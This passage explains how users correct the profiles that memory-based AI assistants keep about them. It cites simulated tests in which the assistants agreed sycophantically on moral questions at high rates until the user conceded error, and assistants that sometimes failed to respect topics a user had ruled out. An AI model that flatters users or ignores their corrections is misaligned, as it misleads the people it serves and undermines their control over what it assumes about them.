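User corrections have strong experimental support, at least in simulation. In tests of Mem0 by Bensal and colleagues, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% with a supportive assistant and only slightly lower, 42.1%, with a critical one. It fell to 6.9% when the simulated user also admitted the mistake. With MemOS, the rate fell from 31.0% to 5.8%.

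Those users took back a claim minutes after making it. A real user would first have to find the error in her profile, perhaps months later. To make errors easier to find, An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should give its evidence, such as her accepting a suggestion on the last three workdays, instead of a confidence score. She could then reply "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". People don't always spot the errors, though. One man in the study by Yun and colleagues agreed with a guess that contradicted his own questionnaire answers.

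The assistant also has to respect the correction afterwards. One PersonaMem-v3 task covers situations where personal context would be unwelcome, including when the user has ruled out a topic. The eight configurations scored between 60% and 83% on it.

Before drafting anything about the job offer, the assistant could show the user its note: "You put work first three times this year: the conference, the holiday and the promotion." She might reply that all three belong to a period that ended with the promotion. If she saw the note only after an enthusiastic draft, the draft might already have influenced her answer and started the self-confirming loop.
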